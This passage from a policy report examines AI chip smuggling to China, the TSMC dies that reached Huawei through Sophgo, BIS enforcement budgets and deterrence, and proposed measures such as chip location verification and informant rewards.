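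Nvidia's sales records are harder to interpret. Grunewald and Fist treat the company's sales to Singapore, 18% of its revenue in 2024, as a sign that many of the chips went to China. Nvidia replied that customers used Singapore for billing and that shipments there were less than 2% of revenue. A company can pay from Singapore for servers that go to a data centre in another country, so the 18% is weak evidence of smuggling.

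C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched government records and trade data for chips. It covered only six months and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Some of the largest recent claims mix smuggling with legal rental. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but the rented chips do not belong in a count of smuggling. He also relays a report by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relies on two people who know her. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), the broadcaster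 YTN later said that the network supplied either chips or access to them. YTN did not establish how much equipment physically reached China, so the 240,000 chips should be left out of any total until someone does.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

For years Nvidia, the company that knew most about the chips, said there was no smuggling to count. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. According to prosecutors, the surge of Supermicro servers had just taken place. Nvidia has also said that illicit trade would burden its business rather than benefit it.

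Huang may not have known about those servers, so his denial was weak evidence that smuggling was rare. Nvidia also had reason to play the problem down, because proof of widespread smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to more countries.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not previously acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

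Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the export controls, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

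His admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because it went against his company's interests. But it does not show whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 50,000 or 500,000.

### A range that is safe to use

A cautious low estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is about 50,000 chips. It starts from Epoch AI's list of 157,000, excludes Megaspeed and the Singapore fraud case, and counts only half of the Supermicro servers. Most of the remaining count depends on the Supermicro allegations, which prosecutors have not yet proved at trial. The Malaysian trade gap, which comes from separate data, suggests a similar or larger number.

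At the high end, a total of around a million chips would mean journalists and investigators had missed the great majority of the trade. That is possible, but no direct evidence supports it. The safest range for the two years is therefore 50,000 to 1 million chips, most likely a few hundred thousand.

Even 50,000 chips over two years averages 25,000 a year, far above the tens or hundreds that CNAS had given as the ideal limit.

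## How did dies made by TSMC end up in Huawei's processors?

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made more than 2 million dies that ended up with Huawei for its Ascend AI processors, according to government officials. A die is a piece of patterned silicon, and a finished processor contains one or more of them, usually packaged with memory. Huawei could not legally buy these dies. They reached it through an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that presented them to TSMC as its own product. The dies probably gave China about as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips together.

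### Why Huawei needed another company's name

Huawei designs AI chips but has relied on other companies to make them. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, released in 2019. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei was then preparing to challenge Nvidia in China, where the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years.

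The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Fortune (2024) reported. In 2020 an expanded foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

That left Huawei with SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, which struggled to make the dies. A factory prints dies on a silicon disc called a wafer, and about 80 Ascend dies fit on each one. CSIS's sources said only about 16 of the 80 worked fully when SMIC made them. SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, the generation of manufacturing technology the Ascend needs. At that rate, 2 million fully working dies would have taken its whole 7-nanometre output for more than six months.

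### What TSMC had to check

As a contract chipmaker, or foundry, TSMC had to find out whether a customer was on the Entity List or buying for someone who was. For a Chinese customer, it also had to find out whether the chip exceeded the performance limits that BIS set in 2022 and tightened in 2023. Sophgo was not on the list at the time, so it could buy advanced chips below those limits from TSMC without a licence.

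Foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about their chips. In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a warning sign, Red Flag 19, to help them catch false answers. A product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. The foundry had to ask about the end user and end use of any such product. If the answers did not resolve the red flag, it was supposed to consult BIS or apply for a licence.

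BIS later explained why this was not enough in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and a chip's speed is hard to work out even with the file.

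The most important gap seems to involve packaging. TSMC exported the dies unpackaged, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to BIS. A bare die has no memory attached, so Red Flag 19, taken literally, may not have covered TSMC's shipments, even though the finished processor would need high-bandwidth memory.

TSMC still had reasons to be suspicious. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. TSMC had also manufactured the original Ascend 910, so some of its engineers presumably knew what a Huawei AI die looked like.

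TSMC wrote in its annual report the following April that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That fairly describes what happens after a die leaves the factory, but it is a weaker excuse for accepting the order, since TSMC knew who the customer was and had to manufacture the design.

### The discovery in October 2024

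Sophgo designed its own AI chips for narrow tasks such as video analysis and had links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines, according to Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Bitmain depended on TSMC's advanced factories, so Heise thought it would be surprising if Sophgo had risked that access by helping Huawei.

The scheme was discovered when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, opened an Ascend 910B. Its analysts matched the main die to a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process designed for high speeds. The packaging resembled TSMC's, but they suspected it was a Chinese copy, which fits the account of TSMC shipping bare dies.

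TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose order reportedly matched the die, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo said that it had obeyed the law and had never had a business relationship with Huawei, and that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called the affair a "catastrophic failure of export control policy".

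The match between Sophgo's order and Huawei's processor is strong evidence that the dies reached Huawei, and a Taiwanese official confirmed to the New York Times that they had. This evidence does not show who passed them on or what Sophgo's managers knew. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List three months later, but a listing requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

It is unclear whether the US government had its own lead. On October 18, 2024, TSMC was already responding to a report in The Information that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had made chips for Huawei. TSMC said it had a "robust and comprehensive export system" for ensuring compliance (Taipei Times, 2024). The department may have found something before the teardown or heard about the teardown early.

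A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies and components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next and more powerful model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* had argued earlier that the 910C contained a single die, made by SMIC. The teardowns contradict the claim about SMIC, at least for those samples. On the number of dies, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* agrees with CSIS that a 910C is two 910B processors packaged together.

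### From dies to computing power

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the number at 2.9 million in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, or roughly $170 per die. Heim's estimate is similar, at nearly 3 million. Both estimates are consistent with the officials' figure, which was a minimum.

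Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Two million dies would therefore make 750,000 working processors, and 3 million would make 1,125,000.

To compare these processors with smuggled Nvidia chips, we need to know how many H100s each one is worth. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running trained models. Patel and his co-authors report that a Huawei system of 384 of these processors performs 300,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 780 trillion per processor. That raw speed is roughly 80% of an H100's and two and a half times an A100's.

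| Dies | 910Cs after packaging losses | H100s' worth, at 60% each | H100s' worth, at 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 750,000 | 450,000 | 600,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1,090,000 | 650,000 | 870,000 |
| 3 million | 1,125,000 | 675,000 | 900,000 |

These totals are close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled by the end of 2025, which is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. TSMC's mistake about one customer may therefore have given China as much computing power as dozens of smuggling networks did over several years.

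The Nvidia chips were more useful for training. DeepSeek reportedly found the Ascends unattractive for it, and in 2024 even Huawei employees complained that their software was unstable. A Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model would have preferred a smuggled H100. But Ascends could be used to run models, which would free Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei did not turn all the dies into 910Cs. Patel and his co-authors thought there were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, a split that uses all 2.9 million dies and allows for no packaging losses. The mix makes little difference to total computing power, since a 910C is roughly two 910Bs.

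The dies also needed high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had time to buy. The American plan to restrict sales of this memory to China leaked in August 2024, but the restrictions did not take effect until December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied about 7 million of those stacks in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Those sales were still legal, so enforcement agents could not have stopped them.

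The same team estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They concluded that Huawei had relied on its stock of TSMC dies in both years while SMIC improved its own production. If they are right, the leak kept Huawei supplied for nearly two years, at a time when Sullivan was saying that the next few years would decide the competition.

### What the government did next

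The government acted quickly at first. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips that could run AI and were made with a 7-nanometre or more advanced process, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

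The rule reversed the starting assumption by requiring foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or below was a restricted AI chip and needed a licence for export anywhere in the world. BIS based the presumption on the process because a foundry always knows which one it is using, whatever the customer says.

A foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways. The designer could be on a list of approved companies, which started with 33 names, including Nvidia and Apple, and excluded firms headquartered in China. An approved packaging company could confirm that the finished product had few enough transistors. Or the designer could come from Taiwan or certain friendly countries and agree to let the foundry send BIS quarterly reports on the designer's purchases. For designers using this third route, the foundry also had to fill in a form with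 questions such as whether the delivery address belonged to a freight company.

Four months later, in May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the worldwide licence requirement. Senator Warren argued, in a letter to Kessler that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released, that this had removed the requirement on which the foundry rule depended, so TSMC might again be free to supply unvetted intermediaries outside China.

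Moolenaar was less alarmed but asked BIS to settle the question. He wrote in August 2026 that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule. BIS (2026) had also restated the presumption that April, when it extended one of the rule's deadlines to the end of the year. So chips may not have got through because of the doubt. But a foundry accused of breaking the rule could have cited the doubt in its defence, and BIS could have removed that doubt with a page of guidance.

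The January 2025 rule also left a way for Chinese designers to keep using advanced processes. TSMC could still check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself and decide that they did not need a licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). A source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19, 2026. On that date, 25 months after the teardown, new rules ended these checks for affected Chinese customers, and TSMC halted some of their orders. Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge a chip's performance, according to Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026).

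Huawei may have kept using TSMC in the meantime. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was getting network chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, with some of the chips made on a more advanced process than the Ascend's. These analysts are well informed, but they did not name the companies, so this second case is only suspected.

### The missing penalty

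Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That figure is twice the estimated $500 million value of the wafers and close to the legal maximum, rather than a prediction of what TSMC would pay. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined", but Reuters had found no public action against the company.

BIS does not appear to have penalized TSMC since. In February 2026, BIS (2026) described a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials as its second-highest penalty ever. Seagate's $300 million penalty was already higher, so BIS could not have fined TSMC $1 billion before then. Moolenaar still called the TSMC penalty "potential" in August 2026, almost two years after the discovery.

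Past settlements suggest that TSMC would pay well below the maximum. Seagate paid about 27% of the value of the hard drives it had sold to Huawei. The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million, about half the value of its $72 million in shipments to Huawei (BIS, 2026). At those rates, TSMC would owe between $135 million and $250 million.

The government had reasons to hesitate. TSMC said it was cooperating, and in March 2025 it had promised to invest another $100 billion in American factories. Washington was also renegotiating trade terms with Taiwan. But the case was the largest known breach of the chip controls, and Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines". The large fine never came, and other foundries would have learned more from a modest one in 2025.

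### Would more agents have caught it?

More agents alone probably would not have caught the scheme. BIS agents mostly work from leads, and this order produced few. Sophgo was a working chip company, TSMC was a trusted manufacturer, and nobody applied for a licence, which would have alerted the bureau to the order. Agents in the United States could not have intercepted the dies, because they went from Taiwan to China without entering the country.

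BIS would have had a much better chance of stopping the orders if it had adopted the presumption in October 2023 instead of Red Flag 19. TSMC would then have needed either a licence for Sophgo's order or an approved packager's word on the finished product. Dies bound for an unknown Chinese packager would have met neither condition, so the change might have stopped most of the orders, at almost no cost to the bureau's budget. It would have burdened the industry more, because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo legally use TSMC's advanced processes, and a broad presumption puts extra checks on many harmless chips.

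BIS wrote the stricter rule within three months of the teardown, which suggests drafting was not the obstacle. Before October 2024, officials did not know how badly the existing checks were failing. BIS had a post in Taiwan, and an official there who understood chip design could have helped them find out by asking TSMC which Chinese customers were ordering large AI dies and who would package them. One or two people could do that work, but they would need different skills from an agent who inspects warehouses.

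The government could also have opened the processors itself. TechInsights needed only a sample and a laboratory, and buying and examining each new Chinese AI chip would cost very little compared with a $191 million budget. The government would have had to test each model repeatedly, because Chinese cloud companies reportedly received the 910B from 2022, before Sophgo's orders, and an early sample might have contained a die made by SMIC rather than TSMC.

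Intelligence agencies were better placed than BIS to learn who was paying for Sophgo's wafers. CSIS says the CIA was deeply involved in enforcing export controls during the Cold War, and argues that the government has let this capacity deteriorate. In a separate analysis, CSIS says the Huawei scheme was discovered "through happenstance", which is a good reason to suspect there were others.

Agents became more useful once the scheme was known, because someone had to trace the payments, find out who had moved the dies from Sophgo to Huawei, and build a penalty case against TSMC. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC had also cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. Each of those firms was a lead, but BIS investigators already averaged more than 20 cases each.

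## How much enforcement would have deterred smugglers?

Enforcement can work without catching every smuggler if enough of them decide the profit isn't worth the risk. In theory, a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught could have deterred smugglers from filling a large order of AI chips, but in practice the chance had to be much higher because the people who made the profit rarely faced the full penalty.

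### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory in a 1968 paper, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). He argued that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. Becker wrote the offender's expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the penalty in money terms, and U is the value the person puts on each outcome.

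The formula is simpler for a smuggler who cares only about average profit. Suppose the smuggler earns G if undetected, but loses that profit and also pays F if caught, which happens with probability p. The average profit is (1 − p)G − pF, so the deal stops being worthwhile once p is greater than G/(G + F).

In 2024, The Information reported a $120 million order of servers. The maximum civil penalty is twice the order's value, or $240 million. If the smuggler's margin is 10%, G is $12 million and the threshold is 12/252, or about 5%. At a 30% margin, G is $36 million and the threshold is 36/276, or about 13%. In Becker's own version, a convicted offender keeps the gain but pays the penalty, which gives similar thresholds of 5% and 15%.

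These low figures could justify a small agency. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one severely enough to keep the expected penalty the same. On this reasoning, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have deterred much of the trade with a few enormous fines, provided it imposed them on people who could pay.

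### Who would have paid?

A foreign shell company with no assets pays nothing, whatever penalty the law allows. The table shows how the threshold for the $120 million order changes with how much the smuggler stands to lose. It includes the rates at which Bosch and Seagate settled over their sales to Huawei.

| Loss on top of the profit | Threshold at a 10% margin | Threshold at a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
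| $240 million, the civil maximum | 5% | 13% |
| $60 million, half the order's value (Bosch's rate) | 17% | 38% |
| $32 million, 27% of the order's value (Seagate's rate) | 27% | 53% |
| The cost of the servers, if officers seize them before the customer pays | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |

Seizing the goods hurts even a shell company. If officers take the servers, the smuggler loses what it paid for them, so the chance of seizure needed to deter it equals its profit margin. If a customer in China has paid in advance, the customer bears the loss instead, which may make the next customer more reluctant to order. Seizures therefore deter people whom BIS could never fine, but officers have to find the servers before they reach China.

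Prison can also deter a smuggler who uses a shell company, because it punishes the person behind the company. Becker measured a prison term in money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner puts on freedom. Suppose a broker stands to make $2 million from a deal and would give up $20 million to avoid prison. The threshold is then 2/22, or 9%. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years, so many people would give up more than $20 million to avoid prison. But American agents can arrest only people who live in the United States, travel there or face extradition. One of the three men accused in the Supermicro case has never appeared in court.

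American sellers are the easiest to deter because they have assets and want to keep exporting. A seller with a 10% margin on the $120 million order has the same 5% threshold as the smuggler if it expects BIS to demand the maximum penalty. If it expects to settle at Seagate's rate, deterring it takes a 27% chance of getting caught.

### What smugglers saw

Smugglers had little reason to fear enforcement in the first three years of the chip rule. The table lists the American AI chip cases described above and some export penalties from the same years.

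| Year | Charges and pleas in AI chip cases | Export penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | – |
| 2023 | None | $300 million from Seagate, for hard drives |
| 2024 | None | About $6.5 million in civil penalties for all products (fiscal year) |
| 2025 | Hao Global plea, charges against Gong and Yuan, Tampa charges | About $140 million from Cadence, for chip-design tools ($213 million before the agencies credited each other's penalties) |

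The Tampa case was the first of these to become public, in November 2025, 37 months after the rule. In fiscal year 2024, BIS imposed about $6 million in civil penalties across all the products it controls, which is about half the profit on a single $120 million order at a 10% margin.

By the end of 2025, the public American cases involved roughly 4,000 to 6,000 chips, including attempted exports. That is about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If the allegations are true, charges brought in 2026, mainly those in the Supermicro case, raise the share to between 10% and 20%.

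A risk of 10% or more would deter some smugglers if they expected the maximum penalty. But smugglers deciding whether to take an order in 2024 could not have known about cases prosecutors had not yet brought. The Supermicro case also accounts for most of that share, so the typical smuggler probably faced a much lower risk.

Black-market prices also suggest that smugglers thought the risk was low. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the median price of a smuggled chip was 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price. A smuggler who paid the suggested price and expected to lose one shipment in four would have lost money at that markup.

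### Warning signs without penalties

BIS could punish sellers for ignoring signs of a violation, but its officials told Senate staff that they had never brought a case on this basis, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Under BIS regulations, a company "knows" about a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one will occur, and BIS can infer that awareness from the company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

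A company could expect to avoid the heavier penalties for a knowing violation unless BIS could prove it had positive knowledge, which rewarded sellers for asking few questions. If BIS had penalised even one company for ignoring obvious warning signs, others would have had a reason to ask more.

BIS officials agreed that they needed bigger fines. In January 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then head of Export Enforcement, said that BIS was about to announce some. The subcommittee's staff noted that BIS had announced none in the following 11 months. BIS officials told the staff that enforcement takes time, but did not say when the fines would come.

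The staff compared export controls with the law against bribing foreign officials. Until 2008, the largest American penalty under that law was $44 million. That year, Siemens agreed to pay $800 million in the United States, and many companies then invested heavily in compliance. Their response is a good example of Becker's point about large penalties, but the authorities also kept bringing cases, so companies had reason to think the risk of getting caught had risen too.

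BIS relied on voluntary cooperation. It told the subcommittee that this let it ask companies for specific changes and get them quickly. The subcommittee's staff agreed that the four chipmakers they studied responded quickly, but none of the four had a compliance programme that fully met BIS's own recommendations. BIS reviewed the export control plans of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, and any improvements it suggested were optional.

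The subcommittee's investigation dealt mainly with ordinary chips in Russian weapons, so it does not show how BIS would have treated a careless seller of AI chips. But the same legal powers apply to both kinds of chip, and members of both parties criticised BIS. Democratic Senate staff did so under a Democratic president. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also complained that BIS was reluctant to penalise violators, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*.

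### Could smugglers outspend BIS fifteen to one?

Grunewald and Fist wrote that smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the AI chip controls. They assumed that smugglers moved 100,000 chips a year and resold them at a 30% markup. At about $30,000 a chip, that gives a gross profit of $900 million, or 16 times the $55 million that Grunewald and Fist counted as BIS's enforcement budget.

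The $55 million is only the defence-related part of that budget. Against the full $86 million, the ratio of profit to budget falls to about 10. The ratio also depends heavily on the markup and the number of chips. Grunewald and Fist say that smuggled chips were not much more expensive than legal ones. At a 10% markup, the profit is $300 million, or 3.5 times the full budget. With the 30% markup but only 25,000 chips a year, the yearly average under the cautious low estimate for 2024 and 2025, the profit is 2.6 times the full budget.

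Other corrections push the ratio up. The $86 million had to cover every controlled product. If a fifth of it went to AI chips, BIS was spending about $17 million on them, and $900 million is more than 50 times that. Ratios of 5, 15 and 50 are therefore all plausible.

Smugglers do not spend all their profit on avoiding detection, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations also work on these cases. A better comparison is between the time and money it takes to create a front company and what it takes to expose one. A smuggler can set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, according to Grunewald and Fist. Former officials told CSIS that uncovering a shell company's illegal activity can take years. Even a much larger BIS would fall behind if it investigated front companies one at a time.

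### How much would have been enough?

Nobody has published an audited estimate of what BIS needed, and the bureau had no current staffing plan. The available benchmarks come from think tanks that wanted more enforcement and from BIS itself, which had an interest in a larger budget. All of these benchmarks cover enforcement for every controlled product, not just AI chips.

| Benchmark | Date | Increase in BIS's yearly budget | Extra enforcement posts |
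|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | November 2022 | $45 million | 48 |
| White House request for 2025 | March 2024 | $32 million | 7 |
| BIS proposal to Congress | 2024 | About $75 million, plus $100 million once | – |
| White House request for 2026 | May 2025 | $112 million | 226 |
| White House request for 2027 | 2026 | $259 million | 422 |

The increases in the White House requests are relative to the $191 million budget and 247 enforcement posts that BIS had in 2024 and 2025.

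CSIS published its estimate less than two months after the chip rule. It recommended $25 million a year for technology, $18.4 million for enforcement posts and $1.2 million for secure offices. It recommended funding both technology and agents because better analysis would identify more suspicious companies for agents to visit. The government therefore had a detailed and fairly modest proposal before it made its first budget request after the rule, in which it asked for two new enforcement posts.

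The technology money could have made a large difference. BIS staff estimated that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. If better systems had halved the time spent searching, the same staff would have had three times as much time for analysis. When the subcommittee's staff examined the systems in August 2024, some searches of the licensing database required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated". Investigators could not search the text of the documents in their own case files.

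In a 2024 proposal that appears in the subcommittee's report, BIS told Congress that it needed about $75 million more a year to meet its enforcement mission. The White House officially requested a $32 million increase that year. Officials had told the government's auditors that they often cut their requests before submitting them, and the gap between these two figures suggests that the cuts could be large. BIS also wanted a one-time $100 million for its computer systems, close to the $125 million over five years that CSIS had proposed.

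Some outside supporters asked only for what the White House had requested. In *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, testimony for the nonprofit Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond (2024) urged House appropriators to provide the full $223.4 million for 2025. He also warned that BIS's workload would keep growing. BIS had fixed its performance limits at the level of the best chips of 2022 and 2023, so a rising share of new chips would exceed them. Forecasters expected production of the H100 alone to triple in 2024.

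Another way to estimate the need is to compare caseloads. BIS's roughly 150 criminal investigators had about 3,450 cases, or 23 each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. To match them, BIS would have needed 345 to 575 investigators, or 195 to 425 more. The 2026 request included 193 special agents, enough to reduce the caseload to about 10 each, the top of the other agencies' range. The agents and support staff in the 2027 request would cost an average of roughly $485,000 per post. At that rate, 195 more investigators would cost about $95 million a year.

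This is the best available estimate of an adequate minimum, but cases at different agencies may not require the same work, and the calculation includes only the cases BIS already had. If better tools and more inspections had uncovered more smuggling, BIS would have needed still more agents.

Hammond also compared the request with the more than $50 billion that the CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department to support American chipmaking. The entire 2025 request was less than 1% of that, but the comparison overstates the gap because the CHIPS money was for several years. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $10 billion a year, and the bureau's $191 million budget is about 2% of that. The government could therefore afford much more enforcement, but the comparison doesn't show how much it needed.

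Grunewald and Fist argued that a bigger budget could pay for itself. They calculated that maximum penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s would cover the increase they supported for 2026. They put that increase at $122 million, based on a White House request of $313 million, but BIS's own budget document lists the request as $303 million, which makes the increase $112 million. At the rate Seagate paid, BIS would need penalties on about 15,000 chips, and on many more if some of the violators were shell companies.

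### What money could not buy

Extra spending would have been most useful before chips reached China, in American warehouses, at sellers' offices and at data centres in Southeast Asia. Once a chip was in China, BIS had little chance of recovering it, and more money would not have lifted the legal limits on American investigations there.

BIS could inspect such places fairly cheaply. It sent pairs of agents, called Sentinel teams, to countries that no export control officer covered, and each team usually completed 25 to 30 checks in a week. On average, BIS found a violation or could not rule one out in about a quarter of all its checks, so more visits would probably have turned up more problems. But the subcommittee's staff reported that the teams had no dedicated budget line and that BIS could check a country without an officer only every two or three years. Checks on AI servers would also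 take longer than an ordinary visit, as the Supermicro dummies showed.

### Cheaper measures

BIS could have asked sellers to do more of the tracking. Grunewald and Fist first proposed in October 2023 that companies notify BIS when restricted chips changed hands or moved abroad. Senator Mitt Romney raised a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist published a simpler version, in which anyone who started a transfer of more than 100 chips would have a month to fill in a standard form. They thought BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget, but BIS had not adopted the idea by then.

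Smugglers would not report their own shipments to China and could split orders to stay below the reporting threshold of 100. But honest manufacturers would report their sales to the front companies, which would give BIS a list of large foreign buyers to visit. If a company failed to report a resale, BIS could penalise it without first proving that the chips went to China. A firm in Bangkok that bought nearly $100 million of servers in a quarter would have stood out.

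Chips could also help prove where they are. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could pass this test with a server in Singapore, but a chip in Shenzhen could not. Grunewald and Fist said chip designers could add the feature to restricted chips through a software update.

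In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a method for checking chips' locations. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025 to require location checks within six months. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

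The Chip Security Act became weaker as it moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets the department choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that buyers could prepare for inspections that weren't random. The Supermicro case supports this, since the accused allegedly had time to disguise dummy servers before an official arrived.

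In November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. On December 3, Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling occurred. That day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, supported a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last that three export-control bills needed to join the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act. Even if it becomes law that month in the committee's version, the requirement could take until December 2027, more than five years after the chip rule.

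Rewards for informants could have worked sooner, because they need no new technology. BIS already offered rewards for some reports, but Grunewald and Fist considered them too weak to reduce chip smuggling much. A bipartisan Senate bill, introduced in April 2025 but not yet law in June, would have paid whistleblowers out of the penalties their information produced. It was modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalty and has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion.

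On the $120 million order, a reward of 10% to 30% of the maximum penalty would be $24 million to $72 million. A smuggler with a 10% margin would make $12 million, so a warehouse worker or accountant could earn at least twice that by reporting the deal. The reward would be much smaller if BIS settled for less than the maximum, and zero if the only violator was an empty shell company. The reward would work best where an American seller had ignored the warning signs, but only if BIS was willing to penalise that seller.

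## Was the obstacle a lack of money or a lack of permission?

BIS agents can open a case and interview a buyer, but senior officials at the Commerce Department decide whether to propose a company for the Entity List, penalise a seller or restrict a new chip. Those decisions cost little, so a small budget does not explain a failure to make them. In late 2026, former officials alleged that Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary in February 2025, and his deputies had held back investigations into chip smuggling. In 2025 the administration also loosened some chip controls and delayed other measures during trade talks with China.

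### "Cases died inside Commerce"

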